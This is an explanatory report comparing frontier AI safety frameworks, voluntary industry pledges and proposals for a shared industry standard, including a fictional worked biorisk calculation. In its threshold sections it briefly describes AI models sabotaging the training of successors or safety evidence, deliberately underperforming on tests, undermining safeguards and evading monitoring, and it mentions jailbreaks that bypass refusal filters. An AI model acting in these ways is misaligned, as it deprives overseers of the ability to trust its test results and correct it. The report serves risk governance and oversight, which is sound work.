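# Shared safety frameworks for frontier AI development, and how far company transparency and outside collaboration can replace external accountability

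## What is a frontier safety framework, and where did the idea come from?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The documents go by different names (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Governance Framework) and differ a good deal in substance. In most of them, the developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain protections in place before going further with that model.

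A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. In July 2023 the White House collected promises from AI companies, and those about particular models applied only to systems more powerful overall than any then released. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as reference points. Companies that signed a later pledge in Seoul defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Laws often define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model.

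### The harms in view

The frameworks mostly concern disasters. Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to harm that a model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left bias, misinformation and privacy to its other safety work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets its threshold at the same dollar figure or "the severe harm or death of many individuals".

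Four dangers come up repeatedly. The first is chemical and biological weapons. Most people can't make them partly because they lack the expertise, and a model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work would remove part of that barrier. The second is cyberattack. A model might find and exploit weaknesses in software faster than people can, or without their help. The third, automated AI research, is less direct. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability, perhaps faster than anyone can prepare safeguards. The fourth is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop it, for example because it has copied itself to other computers and can pay for its own upkeep.

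The frameworks differ in which risks they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of them. Eleven list chemical or biological weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output. Nearly as many list cyberattacks, but only six list automated AI research. About five list loss of control, depending on how one reads labels such as "misalignment" and "advanced autonomy".

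### If a model can do this, then the developer must do that

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In it, a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That ability is the capability threshold, or "tripwire". Once a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

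Both conditions are necessary because each addresses a weakness in the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Even perfect refusals give little protection if the developer loses control of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

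Most of the difficulty is in the test. The conclusive experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they manage to build and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with harmless substitutes, but that is slow and expensive. Developers more often ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, as the Carnegie Endowment primer explains. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to help a weapon maker much, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, and the developer has to act without knowing which.

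One remedy is to have tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of training that also counts improvements in technique). It aimed to have the tests trigger with a sixfold margin to spare, so that a model could not become dangerous between tests.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined whether the model crossed its weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required unless a model was clearly below that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists classifiers that screen questions and answers for weapons content in real time, more than 100 security controls, and early limits on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because model weights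 are very large files, these limits would slow a thief trying to copy them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

### From the White House to Seoul

The first joint promises came before the frameworks and lacked this conditional logic. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), among them Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Palantir. The companies made eight promises. They would

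- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, including help with weapons, help with hacking and the ability to self-replicate;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights as core intellectual property;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
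- do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight commitments ties a test result to a decision. A company could test a model, find that it gave real help with a biological weapon, report this and release the model anyway, while still keeping to the letter of the commitments. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues took effect, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

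*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which METR published on 26 September under its earlier name, ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its present protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. A good policy would name the limits, the protections that are adequate up to those limits, the tests that give early warning, and the response if a model went past a limit, including a pause. It would also explain how outsiders could tell whether the developer was following it. METR expected the proposal to appeal both to people who feared AI catastrophe and to people who thought the fear premature, because development would halt only if dangerous abilities appeared. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR conceded that the science was very new and might produce tests that missed the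 warning signs or constantly raised false alarms.

METR saw another weakness in that careful developers might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend its proposal as a substitute for regulation. It revised that passage a month later, after readers worried that the wording might give the opposite impression.

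Anthropic had been working with ARC Evals and moved first, by a week. Its policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and set up "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. In a footnote, it added that another company's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

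OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework for grading models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It scored each model before and after safeguards. Only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards could be released to users, and only those that scored high or lower could be developed further.

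Google DeepMind introduced its version on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and tests meant to give warning before a model reached one. The framework was less specific than the other two about what the company would do when a model reached a level. According to the Carnegie Endowment comparison, Google had not yet said which safeguards went with which level and would decide case by case.

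Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to pledge to follow a practice that three had already adopted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names all sixteen, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, how they would keep risk below them, and what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge but said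 it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of the year. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already included the same twelve in March 2025 and listed six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published nothing.

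### Three kinds of commitment

A company's own framework, a joint pledge and a law can contain almost the same sentence about biological weapons but bind the company very differently. The company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, allowed changes if the company's board approved them.

A joint pledge is harder to change quietly because rivals and governments have signed or announced it. The White House and Seoul commitments are joint pledges, as is the Accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The Seoul signatories still kept the right to change their approach, as long as they publicly explained why.

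A company under a legal duty no longer decides whether to be bound. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" give legal force to promises that the company drafted itself. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning parts of it into legal requirements.

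### What external accountability requires

External accountability is a duty to answer to an outside body that can obtain evidence, judge it and impose consequences. It requires a standard specific enough that a company could fail it, and access to the evidence, including what the company would rather keep private. The judge must be independent of the company, and failure must bring a consequence that the company cannot waive. A restaurant inspection meets all four requirements: there is a hygiene code, a right to enter the kitchen, an inspector paid by the city, and the power to close the restaurant.

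Anthropic's first policy included several checks on the company's conduct. A designated officer would report to the board every quarter on how well staff were carrying out the policy, and employees would eventually be able to report breaches anonymously. These checks could reveal many problems, but everyone who would receive the reports and decide how to respond belonged to Anthropic's own governing bodies.

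The Seoul pledge gave outsiders a larger role, though with many qualifications. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them. Signatories publish how they carry out the pledge, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In AGORA's copy, they need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check whether they follow their frameworks. *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by Federal Times, noted the same gap in the White House commitments on the day they were announced. Some of those promises called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul pledge also sets no penalty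 for breaking its promises, so under its terms a signatory that missed the February 2025 deadline risked only criticism.

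## What would one safety framework for the whole industry contain?

External accountability first requires a standard specific enough that a company could fail to meet it, and a common framework would supply one. Three pieces of work cover most of what the framework would need to contain.

METR built its list from what companies had already published. Nine elements recur in the twelve policies it compared in December 2025.

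| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

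The counts show only whether a policy covers a subject. A vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Its main criticism of company frameworks is that they lack a well-defined limit on risk. Without one, risk can keep rising as models improve, even if the company adds some safeguards with each improvement.

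*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five company frameworks with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. The standards require an organisation to define risk, justify the limits it sets and connect its findings to the likelihood and severity of harm. It must also record what it doesn't know, check that existing controls work, and give the people responsible enough money and staff. Company frameworks mostly leave these requirements implicit, though the companies may deal with them internally.

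The company frameworks are stronger than the standards on the details of AI. They include quick tests that trigger deeper ones, filters against misuse, gradual release and testing by outsiders, all of which the standards rarely include. Standards bodies wrote their AI guidance before general-purpose models arrived, and ISO reviews a standard only every five years.

### Finding the dangers and limiting the risk

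Risk identification produces the list of dangers that every later step depends on. Many companies start their frameworks from a ready-made list, with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't explain how they would add a new one. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start from published catalogues of AI risks. A developer could leave out a risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or did not apply to the model, and would have to give its reason in writing.

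Staff and outsiders would then explore the model without fixed categories, looking for dangers that nobody had listed. One such danger came with models that can read very long documents. Even if a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, a user can supply it in the prompt, and an assessment of only what the model learned in training would miss this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason for looking this hard in advance: some harms would be irreversible or very large, so developers would have little chance to learn from them.

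The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, suggests four tests for deciding which risks a framework should cover. The model must make the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible way for it to happen, and the harm must be sudden or hard to reverse. These tests keep a framework manageable, but they can exclude harms that build up slowly.

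Risk modelling turns a broad risk such as "biological weapons" into a specific chain of events, including who the attackers are, what they need, where the model helps them and where they might still fail. Nuclear engineers work forward from a first fault to its possible consequences and backward from an accident to its possible causes. A strong framework would have developers document each scenario, the experts they consulted and the probability of each step. Several companies mention threat modelling but rarely disclose the results, so outsiders can't tell why a particular test score should cause concern.

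A developer's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable.

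Campos and colleagues want AI developers to state a probability and a severity in the same way. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a numerical limit on its probability, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly stated its risk tolerance. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still has one in practice, because its safeguards determine how much risk remains, but outsiders can't see what that tolerance is.

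A tolerance also needs a baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with whatever tools are available now. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others release dangerous models. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger but none adds enough to cross a limit. A shared framework would have to choose one, since two companies with different baselines could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It would also need a rule for adding up different risks. Companies usually assess each risk separately under their own frameworks and leave open whether several acceptable risks make an acceptable total.

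### Thresholds and tests

Nobody can directly observe a yearly probability of catastrophe, so developers need measurable indicators. Campos and colleagues propose using them in pairs. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through a model's score on certain tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set value.

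Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect its weights to a specified security level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The risk tolerance and the dangerous score together determine how strong the safeguards must be. A developer that can't make its safeguards that strong must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues think capability is easier to adjust than safeguards in practice, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

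Experts would set the score. A developer might ask them what task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would form a test whose results have a known meaning in the real world. Most company thresholds are described only in words, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, so the developer decides which results meet them.

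The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers need a separate threshold for residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. Here too, companies tend to use words such as "sufficiently minimize" instead of a figure.

Evaluations are useful only if the testers try hard. A model that fails when given a plain question may succeed with software tools, more computing time or some extra training, all of which an attacker could add. Full elicitation means testing with at least as much effort as attackers would use. Campos and colleagues want the results to be an upper bound on what the model can do. They would repeat the tests after set increases in computing power, and also at fixed intervals because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Outsiders would check the methods and run their own tests. A weak framework lets the developer choose the tests, their timing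 and the effort put into them.

A safety margin covers what the tests miss. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a margin that allows for later improvements in the model, failure to draw out its full abilities, and users who get round the safeguards. *Open Problems* (Ziosi and colleagues) finds that company frameworks often have no such margin.

### Safeguards, weight security and internal use

International safety standards rank protective measures by how reliable they are. Making the product inherently safe ranks first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings to users last, because people ignore them. For an AI model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closest to inherently safe design, while filters on questions and answers are guards.

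*Open Problems* cites evidence that carefully selecting training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge in complex scientific fields, though it works less well against simple tendencies such as toxic language. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, because determined users can often restore it. A shared framework could therefore require a result without prescribing a method. Listing safeguards without a required result would leave open whether they are good enough. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how often testers get past the safeguards, or how many successful jailbreaks occur each month.

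Once a model is capable of causing harm by itself, tests can no longer show that it is too weak to be dangerous, so its developer has to show that it won't use its abilities harmfully. Campos and colleagues call methods for doing this "assurance processes", and wrote in early 2025 that none yet gave strong guarantees for large language models. They propose that developers make a credible plan for creating such methods and state the assumptions behind it.

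A strong framework would name the attackers that weight security should stop, from individual criminals to the intelligence services of powerful states, and would have outsiders test the protection. A promise of "appropriate" security doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. Strong security also takes a long time to build. Campos and colleagues would have developers predict a model's abilities before the final training run, so that its protections are ready when the model is. Developers who do this work early also avoid the pressure of a release date.

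None of METR's nine elements deals specifically with internal deployment. Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. If a framework's tests and safeguards apply only at release, a model could spend months writing code or doing research inside the company without them. *Open Problems* cites researchers who suspect that rules for internal deployment may be largely absent. A strong framework would apply the thresholds during training and from the first internal use. It would also specify who may approve that use and what access the model gets.

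### After release

Monitoring shows whether the developer's predictions were right. *Open Problems* distinguishes between information about where people use a model, how they behave when they use it, and what harm results. Companies publish little about any of these. Campos and colleagues would also have developers watch for changes outside the company, such as more criminal use of language models or new tools that make an old model more capable. A company that promises only to "monitor" its models has not committed to act on what it finds. In the strong version of this component, the developer sets figures in advance and reopens the risk assessment if monitoring shows they have been reached.

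An incident response plan should define what counts as an incident, name the person who can restrict or withdraw a model, and specify who must be told and how soon. Company frameworks are ahead of the general standards on this, since some set up channels for reporting serious incidents and ISO 31000 doesn't cover such reporting. Campos and colleagues propose sending these reports to an industry body or a regulator. The plan must also account for how the company released the model, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

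### Governance and revision

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include some form of oversight, so they differ mainly in who can overrule whom. A framework is weak if it names a safety committee without saying who can overrule it. Campos and colleagues would give each risk an owner, a senior manager who makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer would challenge those decisions but not make them, because someone who has to meet a deadline is badly placed to judge whether the deadline is safe. A board committee would oversee both, and internal and external auditors would check whether the whole system works. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code similarly has companies assign responsibility for risk at every level and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

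Companies need to revise their frameworks because the science changes quickly, but a clause that lets a company strengthen its framework also lets the company weaken it. The international standards call for continual improvement, which goes beyond periodic updates. A shared framework could go further by requiring companies to give notice, publish their reasons and get outside review before loosening any limit.

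A shared framework would also need a way to decide what counts as good current practice. The EU's code requires some measures to meet the "state of the art" but doesn't explain how to determine it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) propose in their memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, that a measure should qualify if it is technically feasible, its benefits justify its burden, and independent people can check that it works. Academics, civil society groups and companies could all submit evidence, and the EU's AI Office would decide. If companies' own practice defined the state of the art, they could keep the standard low by all doing little. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that co-wrote the memo, also recommends a register of the measures that currently qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details.

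### A worked example: biological misuse

The figures in this example are fictional. A company plans to offer a model through its own servers, and its framework covers the danger that a lone attacker uses the model to start an epidemic.

| Step | Fictional figure |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most 200 extra expected deaths a year |
| Severity of the scenario | 1 million deaths |
| Yearly probability without the model | 0.1% |
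| Yearly probability with the model and no safeguards | 0.5% |
| Test score at which experts expect that increase | 60% |
| Score at which the company acts, with a safety margin | 50% |
| The model's score | 54% |

The model has passed the 50% mark, so the company treats it as fully dangerous. Without safeguards, it would raise the yearly probability by 0.4 percentage points. Multiplied by a million deaths, that comes to 4,000 extra expected deaths a year, twenty times the tolerance. The safeguards must therefore remove at least 95% of the added risk.

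An attacker can get dangerous help by using stolen weights or by getting past the filters. The company's security staff estimate a 2% chance each year that an attacker will obtain the weights through theft. The filters would be useless after that, so theft accounts for 2% of 4,000, or 80 expected deaths. That leaves 120 for attackers who go through the company's servers. To stay within that figure, the filters must stop about 97% of the remaining danger.

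In a trial, hired testers get past the filters in 8% of their attempts. If the risk from this route falls in proportion, about 314 expected deaths remain. Adding the 80 from theft brings the residual risk to 394, nearly twice the tolerance, so the company holds the model back. It then limits detailed virology help to laboratories whose identity it has checked. In a second trial, the testers succeed in 2% of attempts, and the residual risk falls to about 158. The company may now release the model, provided it reassesses the risk if jailbreaks become more common or its security weakens.

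*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how uncertain the real figures are. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, multiplied estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how often others would stop them, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with planning, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

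That 1.0% had a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 0.6%, also with wide ranges. In the fictional example, if the model added ten times as much danger as the company believed, the same safeguards would leave about 1,580 expected deaths a year, nearly eight times the tolerance.

In a separate survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected the risk to fall close to its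 original level if developers kept their weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and the major economies also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI company controls only the safeguards on its own models, so part of its residual risk depends on what governments do.

### Numerical limits and safety cases

A developer could instead justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the example above, the main claim would be that releasing the model adds no more than 200 expected deaths a year. Supporting claims would be that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, that the filters stop 97% of the danger, and that theft is unlikely. A critic could then challenge each claim separately, for instance by showing that the testers were less skilled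 than real attackers.

Safety cases can include evidence that is hard to quantify, and they put the burden of proof on the developer, but they have serious weaknesses. *Open Problems* notes that engineers developed them for mature technologies, and that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. An argument about known dangers can't rule out unknown ones, and a long, well-organised document may give false confidence. The developer also writes the case itself, so it has an incentive to find its own argument convincing.

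Numbers can mislead too. A single figure may hide a range as wide as Righetti's. Loss of control has no historical record from which to estimate a probability, so a precise figure for it would be mostly guesswork.

A shared framework would do best to require both a stated risk tolerance and a supporting argument. Without a stated tolerance, the developer decides what "safe enough" means in its own safety case, and outsiders can't tell how it arrived at its number unless it gives the argument. Some supporters of safety cases already combine the two by proposing that developers argue the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use. For loss of control, reviewers would have to rely more on the argument than on the number.

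### Should every company follow the same rules?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues for common minimum rules. Companies now define their thresholds differently and often test them with private methods, so outsiders can't easily compare two companies or check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can loosen its thresholds and still claim to be as careful as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to do the same. Common minimums with a shared way of measuring would reduce that pressure, and any company could still set stricter limits.

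The strongest objection is that the measurements aren't good enough. For biological weapons, the important measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) finds few public attempts to measure it in working laboratories. Such studies are slow and expensive and face ethical limits, as *BioTIER* (2026) points out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing results from written tests and laboratory work. It also recommends separate estimates for different users. A lone attacker may gain information from a model and still lack the practical skill to use it, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills.

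Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any numerical minimum. They produced a calculation for cyberattacks, but with illustrative values. Even the current cost of cybercrime is uncertain. One estimate they use puts it at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

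The companies' products also differ. A model that anyone can download is harder to control than the same model behind filters on a company's servers, and a service for a few vetted customers may be safer still. These differences are a good argument against requiring identical safeguards, but a weak one against a common limit on harm. Anterola and colleagues account for them by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for downloadable weights.

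Another worry is that common rules would lock in today's weak practice. The think tank interface describes the regulator's dilemma that specific rules may be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. Eder and colleagues propose one solution, a process that changes the required measures as the evidence changes. It depends on a body with enough expertise and independence to update them, and a slow one could leave an outdated minimum in place for years. Companies might also treat the minimum as all they have to do.

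These objections apply more to some components than to others. Companies could already share definitions, a baseline, rules for how hard to test and a format for reporting results. They may also be ready to share a threshold for automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues would measure the normal pace of AI progress and set the threshold at a clear break from that trend. They think this definition already covers the wording of the three leading companies. A numerical limit for biological risk will have to wait for better evidence. Until then, a shared framework could require each company to publish its own estimate of the risk, with its method and range of uncertainty, so that outsiders could at least see where the companies disagree.

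## How do the leading companies' frameworks differ?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise safeguards for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. They disagree about which other abilities need a threshold and what a company must do when a model crosses one.

The companies revise their frameworks often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own policy, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how it complies with the law. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it still judged its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by the 2025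 thresholds.

In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The security levels come from RAND, a research organisation, and run from 1, which stops amateurs, to 5, which should stop the most capable states.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, own policy | OpenAI, legal document | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated research, misalignment |
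| Form of the thresholds | Four described abilities or uses | Two levels, High and Critical | Three tiers per risk, none yet for manipulation | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
| What crossing one triggers | Planned safeguards; delay only in certain situations involving rivals | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until standards exist | No release unless the residual risk is acceptable | Critical: a safety case before wide release. Tracked: proportionate safeguards |
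| Internal deployment | A published analysis of much riskier models | Safeguards against misalignment if hacking ability is High | Covered in some cases | A safety case for large-scale use of models past the research thresholds |
| Weight security | At least the present controls; about RAND level 4 recommended for the higher thresholds | A High standard; no Critical standard in the document | Encryption, access controls and audits | RAND level 2 with additions, for misuse risks |
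| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | As in OpenAI's own policy | An internal governance body |
| Who may override | Board and trust, if the case relies on rivals' risks | The board | Boards in the US and Ireland have oversight | No outside body |

### Which abilities need a threshold

The frameworks differ most clearly on cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for models that could carry out serious attacks, while Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyberattack threshold. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new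 weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It applies once a model has enough skill, access and responsibility that it could plausibly sabotage important work and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

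OpenAI's own policy has no threshold for this kind of sabotage. It lists five "Research Categories", including deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities and suggests possible responses but has not set levels for them. Its legal document does have tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the top tier when it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

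Google DeepMind's critical levels mark the point where a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could use to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. In April 2026 the company introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which require some assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) places these below the critical levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment. A company with only one threshold has little to do until a model crosses it, so the lower levels should give Google more time to prepare.

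Anthropic and OpenAI set different numerical thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If a normal year's advances amount to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double that pace would bring an 81-fold increase. OpenAI's Critical level requires a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, repeated over several months. A company that tripled its pace could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's.

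Anthropic's alternative test is whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and OpenAI's is whether it has a research agent better than any human scientist. Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define and revised it twice in 2026. In July it decided that a model would not meet the test for faster progress if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed level because other sources of improvement were declining. The shared threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, based on a break from the normal trend, would have to specify how large the break must be and whether this case counts.

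### What a company has promised to do

Anthropic sets out its promises in a table that lists, for each threshold, its own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet its own recommendations but won't guarantee this. Its plans and recommendations differ more at the higher thresholds. If a model could help create new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed, which would probably require RAND level 4 security. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. Its recommendation for the industry includes controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around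 the company's rules on using the model.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally because less careful rivals might race ahead, a risk METR had warned of in 2023. It does promise to delay development and release in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

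A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither promise applies to a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but it has not committed to one.

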